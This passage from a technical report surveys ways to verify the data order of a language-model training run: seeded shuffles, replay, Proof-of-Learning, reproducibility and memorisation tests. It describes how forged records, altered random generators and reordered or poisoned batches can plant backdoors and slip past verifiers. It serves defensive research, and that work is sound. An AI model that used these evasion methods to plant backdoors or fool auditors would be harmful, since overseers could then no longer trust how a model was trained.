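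The static rules can also conflict with a reproducible order. If a script sets one seed at the start and then calls the shuffle without naming a generator, RNGGUARD supplies a fresh random seed, and the verifier can no longer repeat the shuffle. A trainer who wants to follow the rules and keep the order reproducible has to explicitly pass the shuffle a generator with the committed seed.

### Altered generators that pass the tests

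An earlier paper, *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023), demonstrated how much an attacker can achieve by changing a few random bits. The researchers modified PCG64, NumPy's default generator, to attack randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an input many times to estimate how large a change the classifier can withstand. NumPy uses one bit of each 64-bit random number to decide whether a noise value is positive or negative. In one attack, the altered generator changed some of these bits so that more of the noise was positive. The strongest version exaggerated the classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the mildest by up to 18.

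Dahiya and colleagues then ran the 15 statistical tests that the US standards agency NIST recommends for random number generators. A good generator should pass each test at least 980 times out of 1,000. With samples of a million bits, three of the tests detected every altered version. The mildest version of the sign attack passed the simplest test, which compares the numbers of ones and zeros, only 299 times. But NIST's minimum sample for these three tests is 100 bits, and the two attacks that were hardest to detect became noticeable only above 100,000 bits. The attack therefore depends on the tester using small samples. The unmodified Mersenne Twister also failed most of the tests, including the simplest one in all 1,000 runs. That result is implausible for such a well-studied generator. The Mersenne Twister produces 32 bits at a time, so the cause may be that half of each 64-bit number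 was blank.

Better statistical tests would not solve the problem for data orders. An attacker could replace the generator with a strong cipher and a key that only they know. The output would pass any practical test, but the attacker could predict all of it. Dahiya and colleagues also report that the NIST tests take hours, which rules out running them continuously during training.

A public seed allows a much stronger check. The verifier can run their own copy of the generator and compare the resulting schedule with the trainer's, number by number, which exposes an altered bit if it changes even one position. The verifier's copy must come from a separate source, because an attacker who tampered with a shared library would have altered both schedules in the same way.

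### Proving a shuffle without revealing it

Cryptographers use the term "verifiable shuffle" for a different procedure, in which the order stays secret. In some electronic voting systems, a server rearranges a list of encrypted votes and encrypts them again so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. The server must prove that it hasn't dropped or replaced any votes without revealing the order it used. Andrew Neff published an efficient proof for this in 2001, and Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth published one in 2012 whose length grows roughly with the square root of the number of votes.

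Neff's proof relies on a fact about polynomials. Treat the items in the original list as numbers a₁ to a_N and those in the shuffled list as b₁ to b_N, and compare

(x − a₁)(x − a₂)…(x − a_N) and (x − b₁)(x − b₂)…(x − b_N)

The order of the factors doesn't affect the product, so if one list is a rearrangement of the other, the two products are equal for every x. Otherwise, they agree for fewer than N values of x. The verifier picks x at random from around 2²⁵⁶ values, so a server that has changed any item has practically no chance of passing. The cryptography lets the server prove that the products match without revealing the items or their order.

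The proof doesn't establish that the order was random. A server that left the list unchanged, or sorted it, would pass. Voting systems address this by sending the votes through several servers in turn, so the final order is unpredictable if at least one server shuffled honestly. For a training run, a verifiable shuffle alone would show that the trainer used every committed sequence exactly once, but it would not prevent reordering or reshuffling.

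Most trainers don't need such a proof, even if their data is private. The schedule contains only sequence numbers, which reveal nothing about the text, so the trainer can publish the seed and let anyone recompute the order. A hidden shuffle is useful when the order itself has to stay secret, which can happen with differential privacy or when several organisations pool their data and want to hide which sequences came from whom. The trainer then also has to prove that the hidden order came from a fairly drawn seed, which takes a more general cryptographic proof.

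## Replaying parts of a training run to check the order

A trainer can publish a fair data schedule and then train on a different one. The schedule, its seed and its Merkle root exist before the finished model does, so none of them shows which order produced the weights. The Pythia team seems to have accidentally published the wrong order for one model, and a dishonest trainer could do the same deliberately.

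Replay checks whether the committed schedule produces the trainer's weights. The verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the batches that the schedule lists next, and compares the result with the trainer's next checkpoint. If the two match exactly, it doesn't matter whether the trainer really used those batches, because the weights are the same as if they had. If every segment passes and the starting weights were fair, the final model is the one the schedule should have produced.

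A replay rarely matches the original run exactly, because different hardware gives slightly different results, so the verifier has to tolerate some disagreement. Replaying the whole run would take as much computation as training did, so the verifier usually replays only a sample of segments. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the effects of reordering within the tolerance or by reordering data only in segments that the verifier doesn't replay.

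### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, turned replay into a full protocol. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that they had trained it, and companies to be able to check work they had handed to untrusted machines. During training, the trainer records:

- the weights after every k updates
- the numbers of the examples in each batch
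- a hash of each batch's contents
- the settings for each update, such as the learning rate

The trainer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier checks it as follows:

1. Test whether the starting weights look random. If the trainer started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
2. Within each epoch, measure how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, and select the Q largest moves.
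3. For each selected move, check the hashes of the batches and repeat the k updates.
4. Measure the distance between the replayed weights and the recorded ones, and reject the record if it exceeds a fixed tolerance, δ.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest weight changes because genuine updates tend to be small, while a forger who stitches a record together is likely to leave a large jump somewhere. Their test of the starting weights detected that a small image classifier was no longer random after seven updates on average, and a larger one after a single update. But the test doesn't reveal whether the trainer tried many random starts and kept a convenient one. Deriving the starting weights from a fairly drawn seed solves this because the verifier can recompute them.

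The original protocol can miss ordering attacks because the verifier repeats whatever order the trainer recorded. A trainer who sorted the data by loss and recorded this honestly would pass. To catch this, the verifier has to take the batches from a schedule that the trainer committed to beforehand, generated from a seed the trainer couldn't choose.

The record also takes a lot of space. Suppose the reference run trains a model with 7 billion weights. To resume from a checkpoint, the verifier needs the optimiser's state as well as the weights, and Adam keeps two running averages per weight. At four bytes per number, each checkpoint takes 84 GB and all 250 take 21 TB, a little more than the training data. Trainers save checkpoints anyway in case of crashes, but they would have to keep all of these until the verifier had finished.

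### Forged records

Jia and colleagues argued that a thief who had only the final weights would need at least as much computation to forge a record as honest training takes. This claim held up for about five months, until Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records by placing fake checkpoints very close together, for example along a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones. They then altered the training images slightly until an update on them barely moved the weights. The recorded and replayed moves were both tiny, so the difference between them stayed within the tolerance.

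Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the forgery worked only with loose settings. On CIFAR-100, the forgers had assumed 100 updates between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10% of the distance between two independently trained models. When Fang and colleagues made both numbers ten times smaller, the forgery failed.

They also found an easier forgery, in which the forger leaves the images alone and records a learning rate close to zero. The replay then barely changes the model's weights, whatever the data, and it passes because each fake checkpoint is close to the last one. This fooled a verifier who replayed every update, and took less computation than running the model once per update. In the reference run, 250 evenly spaced fake checkpoints would each cover 0.4% of the total distance, so any fixed tolerance above that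 would let the whole forgery through.

Their other attack exploits the rule for choosing what to replay. If the verifier checks the five largest updates in each epoch, the forger computes five genuine updates with a high learning rate and fills in the rest of the epoch with small steps along a straight line. The verifier therefore always picks the five genuine updates.

A different kind of forgery comes directly from the 2021 ordering attack, in which a chosen batch imitates the gradient of another batch. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) applies this to training records. The forger takes a genuine run and searches a different dataset for batches that would have produced nearly the same updates. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how the same model then appears both to have been trained on certain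 examples and not to have been. An ordering attacker could use this to hide the attack, by training on batches that plant a backdoor and then searching for harmless-looking batches to record instead.

Most of these forgeries need freedom that a committed run doesn't allow. If the trainer has fixed the schedule, the data and the learning rates in advance, they can't alter images, swap in other batches or record a tiny learning rate. If the verifier picks the segments at random after receiving the record, the trainer can't influence which ones are checked. The remaining weakness is the tolerance, which matters more here than it did for Proof-of-Learning, where a forgery counted as a success only if it took less computation than honest training. A trainer who wants to plant a backdoor has already done the training run and may be willing to do extra computation.

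Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that scales with the size of the change in the model's weights. In the version they tested, the gap between the recorded change and the replayed one must be smaller than both changes. This stopped every forgery known at the time, including the one that uses a near-zero learning rate. That replay barely changes the weights, so its gap from a real change is too large to pass. They don't claim this is the best possible rule.

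The rule is still loose for checking order, because two moves can pass while pointing almost 60 degrees apart. In the two-example model from the beginning of this report, one order moved the weight to 0.10 and the other to 0.09. The gap of 0.01 is far smaller than either move, so a verifier using this rule would accept both orders. A rule that catches invented records may miss a real run with the wrong order, so checking order requires a much tighter tolerance. How tight it can be depends on how much honest runs differ from each other.

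### Why honest replays disagree

Computers store most numbers in training as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of additions can change the total. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and then adding 1 gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it rounds the result to −65,504 because the format can't represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

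A graphics processor (GPU) adds up long lists of numbers in parallel pieces, and different models divide the work differently. Badash and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Ampere chips multiply 16-bit matrices by adding eight products to a running total and then adding the next eight, while the newer Hopper chips add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions.

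Each difference is tiny, but every update starts from the result of the previous one, so the differences grow. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small classifier with the same starting weights and the same batches. After one update, the two copies differed by about 0.1% of the distance between independently trained models. After the full run of 78,000 updates, they differed by about 95% of that distance. Software settings that force repeatable calculations reduced this to 57%, but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Because the differences accumulate, the verifier has to restart from a saved checkpoint at the beginning of each segment.

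In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU with the right software settings, but not on a different type. The simplest solution is therefore for the verifier to use the trainer's hardware and software. The verifier may be able to do this inside the trainer's data centre, but would then have to trust machines that the trainer controls. The experiment also didn't cover adding numbers across machines, which happens in runs on thousands of GPUs.

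Random number generation can also differ between GPUs. With the same seed, one of PyTorch's random functions gave identical results on five types of GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. Beyond that length, one older model produced different values, and others did so at greater lengths. Shuffling a billion sequence numbers on a GPU could therefore give a different data schedule on a different chip, so it is better to shuffle on a CPU with a fully specified generator.

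### Making the results match exactly

Srivastava and colleagues use rounding to remove differences between GPUs' results. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, which should remove small differences in the last digits. This fails when a value lies near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, one GPU might get 2.4999 and another 2.5001, which round to 2 and 3. So the trainer logs which way they rounded values near such a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions. For a value close to 2, both GPUs round to 2 anyway, so the log marks the trainer's choice as one to ignore.

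With this method, the weights matched bit for bit on three types of NVIDIA GPU, in full training of ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and fine-tuning of the language model GPT-2 (117 million). The trainer can therefore publish a Merkle tree of checkpoint hashes. An auditor who repeats the run and gets a different root can compare hashes with the trainer to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. Each comparison halves the remaining range, so the reference run needs eight. A judge then has to repeat only one segment to decide who is right. A verifier could also use the method on a sample of segments and, because the match is exact, would not have to allow a margin of error that an attacker could exploit.

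The size of the log makes this impractical for the reference run. GPT-2 needed about 20 MB per update, with only 512 tokens in each update. A batch in the reference run has 32,000 times as many tokens. If the log grows in proportion, even a model as small as GPT-2 would produce 640 GB per batch and 160 petabytes over the whole run. A trainer who could repeat segments exactly on the original hardware might produce logs only for the segments the verifier chose, but ten segments would still need 6.4 petabytes. Nearly all of the logged data would be unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per update. The log could be much smaller if the trainer could predict which values would need correcting, but nobody has found a reliable way to do that.

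A dishonest trainer could also misuse the log by choosing the rounding directions that lead to a preferred model. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives the trainer little power, because so few values are affected. They also found that changing the data order moved the final weights by 133 on average, while changing the GPU moved them by 1.1. They argue that a client who accepts any random order should therefore hardly worry about rounding. This argument is suggestive at best, because it compares typical differences rather than ones picked by an attacker. The measurements are still encouraging for replay, since a completely different order should be easy to tell from hardware noise.

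Another solution, used in Verde, a system by Arun and colleagues (2025), is to make every machine add numbers in the same fixed order. Verde needs no rounding log, because both sides get the same bits. However, GPUs are fast partly because each type can arrange the work to suit its hardware, so fixing the order reduces speed. Badash and colleagues say that turning off such hardware features often slows training significantly. The slowdown affects the entire run, including segments that nobody will ever check.

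Their own system, Hawkeye, leaves the extra work to the verifier instead. They fed carefully chosen numbers to NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units to work out the order of additions, the number of digits kept and the direction of rounding. They then wrote a program that imitates those units on an ordinary processor. It reproduced 100,000 random multiplications of 16-by-16 matrices with every bit correct. The trainer doesn't have to change anything or keep a log, and only has to say which GPU they used.

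Hawkeye is still far too slow for a large run. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices took between 41 and 53 seconds on a desktop-class processor. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so at this speed a single batch of the 7-billion-weight reference run would take one such computer about eight years. Badash and colleagues suggest that a version for GPUs would be faster. They haven't yet reproduced a whole model, which would also require imitating operations such as attention. For now, Hawkeye could help settle a dispute that the two sides have already narrowed down to one calculation.

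### Measuring how much disagreement is normal

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, try to measure how much honest replays differ. Before the real run, they train honestly for a short time on several types of GPU and record the differences. During an audit, the verifier replays a segment, then computes the gradient on one batch twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the trainer's. The differences between the two gradients must stay below three times the largest honest differences.

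Earlier checks reduced the comparison to a single distance, which can hide a large change to a few weights among millions of others. OVIG instead sets separate limits for the median difference, the 90th percentile, the maximum and other points in the distribution. This boundary seems fairly stable. On ten types of GPU, it wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest updates even before the threefold increase. After the increase, the highest rate of wrong rejections was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues set the boundary with one dataset and used it on another.

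They tested five kinds of attack on language, image-recognition and image-generation models, the largest being Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The attacker skipped a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with less precision than promised, altered the input data, or added a small push towards a chosen wrong answer to each update. The verifier caught the first four every time. In the fifth, the attacker knew the boundary and made the push as strong as possible without crossing it. This kind of attack changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B when there was no check, but none when the push had to stay within the boundary.

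The same test shows that a simple distance check weakens as segments get longer. When the verifier compared weights by distance, as in Proof-of-Learning, the attack on Qwen3-4B never succeeded with one update per segment. It succeeded 13% of the time with 100 updates, 31% with 400 and 100% with 2,000. The reference run has 1,000 updates per segment. OVIG blocked the attack at every length.

None of the five attacks only reorders the data. The closest is altering the input. On Qwen3-4B, with one update per segment, changing a single token pushed the differences to about 700 times the boundary, and swapping in a different batch should be at least as visible there. But over a long segment, reordering the same batches leaves the sum of their gradients roughly unchanged and affects the weights only through the much smaller second-order term. Someone would have to test whether this effect exceeds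 the boundary after 1,000 batches. Reordering is easier to detect with short segments, because when each segment has one batch, any reordering amounts to replacing the batch.

Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimiser's state. An attacker could change the running averages that Adam stores in a checkpoint, without changing the weights, to push the next updates in a chosen direction. Replaying the next segment would reproduce the result because it would start from the altered averages. The verifier could detect the change only by replaying the previous segment and comparing the averages at its end. OVIG includes such a comparison, but nobody has tested it against an attacker, and the overhead measurements used plain SGD, which has no such averages.

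The table compares the measured costs of rounding logs, Hawkeye and OVIG.

| Source | Tested on | Extra computation | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | ResNet-50 and GPT-2, three types of GPU | Trainer takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times | 18 to 96 MB of logs per update |
| Badash and colleagues | Single matrix multiplications, three GPU designs | None for the trainer; 41 to 53 seconds per large multiplication for the verifier | No logs |
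| Su and colleagues | Four models, ten types of GPU | 14.3% of the training run | 46.5 GiB of checkpoints |

The OVIG figures are for a modelled run of a million updates that trains only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. A committee of five replays 25 of the run's 500 segments. Training all the weights of a large model would need far bigger checkpoints, but OVIG is the only one of the three that looks practical for a run similar to the reference run.

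### Asking several providers to run the same segment

A customer who rents computing power may not have the hardware to replay parts of a training run. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) suggests hiring other providers to do it. One provider trains the model, and the customer has the others repeat randomly chosen segments of the run. The models from honest providers should cluster tightly, and a model from a provider who inserted a backdoor should stand out.

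The customer compares the models by how they respond to test inputs with parts masked out. Comparing the weights was less reliable, because an attacker using a low learning rate could plant a backdoor while barely changing them. In 15 trials with 16 providers each, half of them malicious, the method classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly. It needed at least six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy, which may be hard to arrange for a large model. It also assumes that the malicious providers don't work together.

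This method cannot confirm a data order as it stands. The honest providers used different random seeds, so each shuffled the data differently, and the method treats those differences as normal. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues argue in a footnote that a maliciously reordered batch would still produce an unusual update, but the backdoors in their main experiments all relied on trigger patterns in the data. A customer could instead give every provider the same committed schedule. The honest results would then differ only through hardware noise, which should make them cluster more tightly and make a wrong order easier to spot.

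The behavioural comparison may also let too much manipulation through. When Su and colleagues tried a version of it with seven providers against their strongest attack on Qwen3-4B, the attack still changed 64% of the targeted answers. The comparison also takes a lot of compute. Sending ten segments of the reference run to six extra providers would mean training on 60,000 more batches, equal to 24% of the run.

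### How many segments to replay

Even an exact replay checks only the segments that the verifier selects. Each replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so if an attacker planted a backdoor in segment 40, a replay of segment 41 would start with the backdoor in place and pass. To detect the attack, the verifier has to replay segment 40 itself.

If t of the 250 segments are bad and the verifier replays r of them at random, the chance of picking at least one bad segment is

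1 − C(250 − t, r) / C(250, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. This assumes that a replay always exposes a bad segment.

| Bad segments | Chance with 10 replays | Chance with 25 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 238 |
| 5 | 19% | 41% | 112 |
| 25 | 66% | 94% | 27 |

Ten replays take 4% of the computation of the original run. If that run took 30 days, the trainer's whole cluster could do them in 29 hours, but a verifier with a hundredth of the hardware would need 120 days.

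Spot checks work well against an attacker who has to interfere throughout the run, like the one who sorted the data in every epoch, but they are poor protection against a short attack. In the experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, three to five chosen batches were usually enough for a backdoor, and in the reference run these would fit into a single segment of 1,000 batches. Ten random replays would miss that segment 96% of the time. With larger batches, the attacker might need more of them, but a verifier can't assume that the attack would extend into a second segment.

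Shorter segments improve detection only when they divide the attack among several segments. If only one segment is bad, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the verifier replays, whatever the segment length. If every batch were its own segment, five bad batches would make five bad segments, and a verifier replaying 4% of the run would find at least one of them 18% of the time. But the trainer would then have to keep 250,000 checkpoints, or 21 petabytes for a model with 7 billion weights.

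A small chance of getting caught may be enough to deter a company with a lot to lose. Su and colleagues build on this by making the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. For their example job, the required deposit was $2,436 when the committee checked 1% of the segments and $493 when it checked 5%. The calculation assumes that providers act rationally for financial gain. It doesn't cover an employee who tampers with the company's data loader or an outsider who has broken into its storage, because neither has a deposit to lose.

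The trainer should commit to every checkpoint, including the optimiser's state, before a beacon value determines which segments are replayed. OVIG works this way. A trainer who knew the segments earlier could train honestly in those and do as they liked in the rest.

Replay works better when every batch is also compared with the committed schedule as it arrives, which takes little compute. A trustworthy log of these comparisons covers all 250,000 batches, so an attacker in the storage system can't avoid detection by choosing a segment that nobody replays. The replays then only need to confirm that the logged batches are the ones that changed the weights.

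### Choosing segments by suspicion

A verifier can improve the odds of catching manipulation by replaying segments that look unusual, such as those with a jump in the loss, a restart, skipped batches or a very large change in the weights. Tests of what the model has memorised can also point to segments where the data may differ from the schedule.

Suppose such signals flag 25 of the 250 segments, and the one bad segment has an 80% chance of being among them. Ten replays chosen at random from the flagged segments would find it 32% of the time, compared with 4% for ten chosen from the whole run. But replaying only flagged segments would never catch an attacker who knows how to avoid the signals. If the verifier replays five flagged segments and five of the rest, the chance of catching an ordinary attacker is 16%, and the chance of catching one who avoids the signals is 2%.

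The careful attacker is a realistic worry, because the forgery that defeated the rule of checking the largest moves worked in this way. The verifier can make such an attack harder by keeping the signals secret until the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, and by always choosing some segments at random. Concentrating checks on the end of the run would be a mistake, because poisoned data added late was not reliably the most effective in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

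## Detecting the data order from the model's weights and outputs

A verifier who can replay only a few segments can check the rest with less computation by looking for traces that the data order leaves in the model. Language models do slightly better on text they saw recently than on text they saw long ago, and a verifier can measure the difference by running the model. Such tests could cover every segment of the reference run using about 1% of the training computation. They can show that a claimed order is roughly right, but they are much coarser than replay and would miss an attack that rearranges a few batches.

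### How the trace forms and fades

An update on a batch usually lowers the loss on that batch more than on other text, but later updates gradually reduce this advantage. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured this in OLMo 2 by comparing a model that had seen a copy of a document with a control that hadn't, and training both on identical data afterwards. The advantage fell to 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied duplicated sequences in Pythia and attributes their fading to conflict with the other training data.

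The learning rate also affects the strength of the trace. In the OLMo 2 study, the learning rate fell steadily to zero, and documents placed after update 20,000 had a peak advantage only about a quarter as large as that of documents placed before update 4,000. The mix of training data also changed over the run, so the learning rate may not be the only cause. Late documents left a weaker trace, but it had less time to fade. These two effects nearly cancelled, so in the finished model the advantage was almost the same for documents placed anywhere in the first 90% of the run. A verifier with only the finished model could wrongly conclude that nothing had faded.

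The *Hubble* (2025) models remembered passages inserted only early in training less well than passages inserted late. But *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) reports that the batches a finished model retains best need not be the last ones, and that the optimiser's settings largely determine which batches it retains best. The verifier therefore needs to know the learning rate and optimiser settings to judge what pattern of retention an honest run should produce.

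### The memorisation score

Choi and colleagues measure the trace with a memorisation score. For a training example d and a checkpoint with weights W, it is

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

The held-out text comes from the same dataset, but the model never trains on it. Choi and colleagues take it from the end of the seeded shuffle, so the trainer can't handpick it. The test uses the change in the score over segment i, which runs from checkpoint i − 1 to checkpoint i:

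Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average held-out loss falls from 3.00 to 2.99 during a segment, while the loss on one sequence falls from 3.10 to 3.04. The sequence's score rises from −0.10 to −0.05. The score is negative at both checkpoints because the sequence is harder than average, but its loss fell by more than the held-out average, which suggests that the model trained on it during that segment. One sequence is weak evidence because losses also vary for other reasons, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many sequences.

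To test whether a claimed segment fits its checkpoint, the verifier takes three steps:

1. Sample sequences from the whole training set, compute their changes in score over the segment, and find the median.
2. Sample sequences from the claimed segment and count how many have a change above that median.
3. Calculate the chance of a count at least this high if each sequence had a 50% chance of being above the median.

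If the claimed order is unrelated to the real one, the count follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 100 sampled sequences, the expected count is 50, and the chance of 65 or more is about 0.002. A verifier who found 65 could be fairly confident that the claimed segment was related to the checkpoint. The verifier can also pool weaker evidence across checkpoints. Sampling five sequences from each of the reference run's 250 segments gives 1,250 sequences. A count of 688 would be only 55% of these, but the chance of a count that high would be about 0.0002.

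A low probability rules out only an unrelated order. Suppose 65% of the sequences in an honest segment would be above the median. If the trainer secretly replaced half the segment with other data, about 57.5% of the claimed sequences would still be above it. In a sample of 1,000, an unrelated order would produce a count that high about one time in a million, so the segment would easily pass even though half its data had been replaced.

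Choi and colleagues have a better test for missing data. The verifier finds the range that contains the lowest 10% of changes in score on held-out text. Skipped sequences should fall in this range about 10% of the time, and sequences the model trained on should do so much less often. If 2% of the claimed sequences fall there, at most about a fifth of the segment is missing. The test should also detect large movements between segments, because a sequence that the trainer moved is missing from its original segment. However, the experiments covered only deletion.

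### Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one epoch, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the memorisation score for each segment's data was highest at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then declined. The pattern also appeared in a two-epoch run with a new random order in each epoch. It disappeared when they scored a run against a random order it hadn't used, so a verifier should be able to tell when a trainer has swapped the entire order for another.

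The same pattern appeared in Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. It was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging for larger runs, but it weakened late in training as the learning rate fell. In the last 18 checkpoints of the smallest model, changes in score on recent training data and on held-out text overlapped closely. The 1-billion-parameter model still showed a clear pattern at the end, sometimes with a sample of only 0.1% of the data.

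They then tried four ways of giving the verifier a false training record:

| Attack | What the trainer does | What the memorisation tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins checkpoints from two runs and presents them as one run | Memory of earlier segments stops abruptly at the join |
| Interpolation | Invents checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | The usual peak is missing at the invented checkpoints |
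| Subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data | The estimate of missing data rises |
| Addition | Trains on extra data without reporting it | No visible difference |

None of the four is an ordering attack, but the failure to detect added data is still relevant because an attacker could insert a few harmful batches and still train on all the scheduled data. The verifier can't score text they don't know about. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes this as a common limit of statistical tests, which can usually show that a model trained on certain data but not that it didn't train on other data. Replay detected the additions in these experiments, and an unusually large change in the weights showed where to look, but a modest addition to a few segments would probably escape both checks.

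Choi and colleagues say that their method can't detect small additions, inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. A trainer might also hide a large change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than reported. Su and colleagues found a similar weakness in a memorisation test. When it was the only check, their targeted attack succeeded as often as with no check.

The tests need little computation because computing the loss on a sequence takes about a third as much as training on it. For each sampled sequence, the verifier computes about four losses, including those for the comparison texts. A 1% sample therefore adds 4 × 1% × ⅓, or 1.3% of the original computation. If the reference run took 30 days, the trainer's cluster could run the tests in under ten hours, compared with 29 hours for replaying ten segments. A verifier with a hundredth of the hardware would need 40 days.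 These figures exclude the computation for replaying any segments the verifier then selects.

### Rearrangements within a segment

The score compares two checkpoints, so it can show whether a sequence contributed to training between them, but not at what point in that interval. An attacker could reorder all 4 million sequences within a segment of the reference run without moving any of them out of their assigned segment.

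The memorisation test would therefore miss the most worrying attacks, such as sorting the sequences by loss or using them to assemble a few batches that plant a backdoor.

An attacker who moves sequences between segments may also go undetected. Moving enough sequences to build five special batches would disturb only 0.5% of a segment, and the estimate of missing data isn't that precise. For the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, the estimate was about 5% even when nothing was missing.

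More frequent checkpoints would narrow the blind spot but take up far more storage. The memorisation test needs only the weights, which come to 28 GB per checkpoint for a model with 7 billion weights, while replay also needs the optimiser's state.

| Batches between checkpoints | Sequences per segment | Weights only | With optimiser state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 million | 7 TB | 21 TB |
| 100 | 400,000 | 70 TB | 210 TB |
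| 10 | 40,000 | 700 TB | 2.1 PB |
| 1 | 4,000 | 7 PB | 21 PB |

Testing every batch separately, using a sample of 100 sequences from each (2.5% of the data), would take about 3.3% as much computation as training. But it's unclear whether one update leaves a strong enough trace to detect, since the main experiments measured the effect of 1,000 updates. Across 250,000 tests, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also flag about 250 honest batches.

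The trainer doesn't have to keep every checkpoint until the end. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) has the trainer commit to each epoch's checkpoints with a Merkle root. A random draw then selects the segments to check, and the trainer deletes the rest. In experiments on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, this reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17. The reference run has only one epoch, so its trainer would have to commit more than once per epoch. With a checkpoint every ten batches and a commitment every 1,000, the trainer would hold about 2.8 TB of weights at a time, plus any segments the draws had selected. To cover the whole run, the verifier would have to test the checkpoints before the trainer deleted them.

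The verifier should also compute the memorisation scores independently. SciCheck includes a test of gradient statistics that the trainer records during the run. Nguyen and colleagues found that a fabricated record that reused genuine statistics looked no more suspicious than an honest one. Memorisation scores reported by the trainer would be just as easy to invent.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer repeat only a suspicious segment on their own cluster, saving checkpoints closer together so that the verifier can run the memorisation tests on them. A checkpoint every ten batches would add 2.8 TB of weights. But a dishonest trainer could follow the correct order the second time. The verifier would notice only if the repeated segment's final weights differed too much from the original checkpoint, and a rearrangement within the segment might not change them that much.

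### Matching a finished model to an order

The palimpsestic test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, named after parchment that has been erased and written on again, needs no intermediate checkpoints. They designed it for a developer who wants to know whether someone else's model derives from theirs. The developer samples sequences from their own training data, gets the probability that the other model assigns to each one, and checks whether sequences that came later in training tend to have higher probabilities. The developer measures this with the rank correlation between training order and probability, which is 1 if the two rankings match perfectly and averages 0 if they are unrelated.

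The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many sequences. With a million sequences, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero, and the probability of one that high arising by chance is about 10⁻²³. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of the observed correlation arising by chance was at most 10⁻⁸.

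Some text is easier to predict than other text regardless of training, and this can hide the effect of order. Kuditipudi and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that a second, independent model gives to the same sequence. The result depends heavily on this reference model. For one 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model tested on 20 million tokens, the probability of getting such a high correlation by chance was 0.21 without a reference model, 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with another Pythia model of the same size, trained on nearly the same data in a different order. A verifier checking a new commercial model may not have such a similar model to use as a reference.

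The verifier otherwise needs only the claimed order of a random sample of sequences and the model's probabilities for them. If the model returns only text, the verifier can estimate the probabilities by asking it to continue each passage. For OLMo-7B, one continuation for each of 3 million passages gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a test on a commercial model would cost about $180 at May 2025 prices. They also suggest that developers who want to keep most of their data private could disclose the order of just one part, such as Wikipedia articles.

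The trace can survive a lot of further training. After 70,000 additional steps, a Pythia model still matched the order of its first 70,000 steps, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. Three fine-tuned models with weak matches had become much worse at predicting their original training data, so further training can erase the trace but may also damage the model.

The palimpsestic test can only check orders that someone proposes. It exposed the mislabelled Pythia model because a second published order was available to try. If a trainer had used a secret order throughout, the published order would show no correlation, but the test wouldn't reveal the order actually used. The test would also miss small changes. Rearranging the batches within one of the reference run's 250 segments would barely affect a correlation across the whole run.

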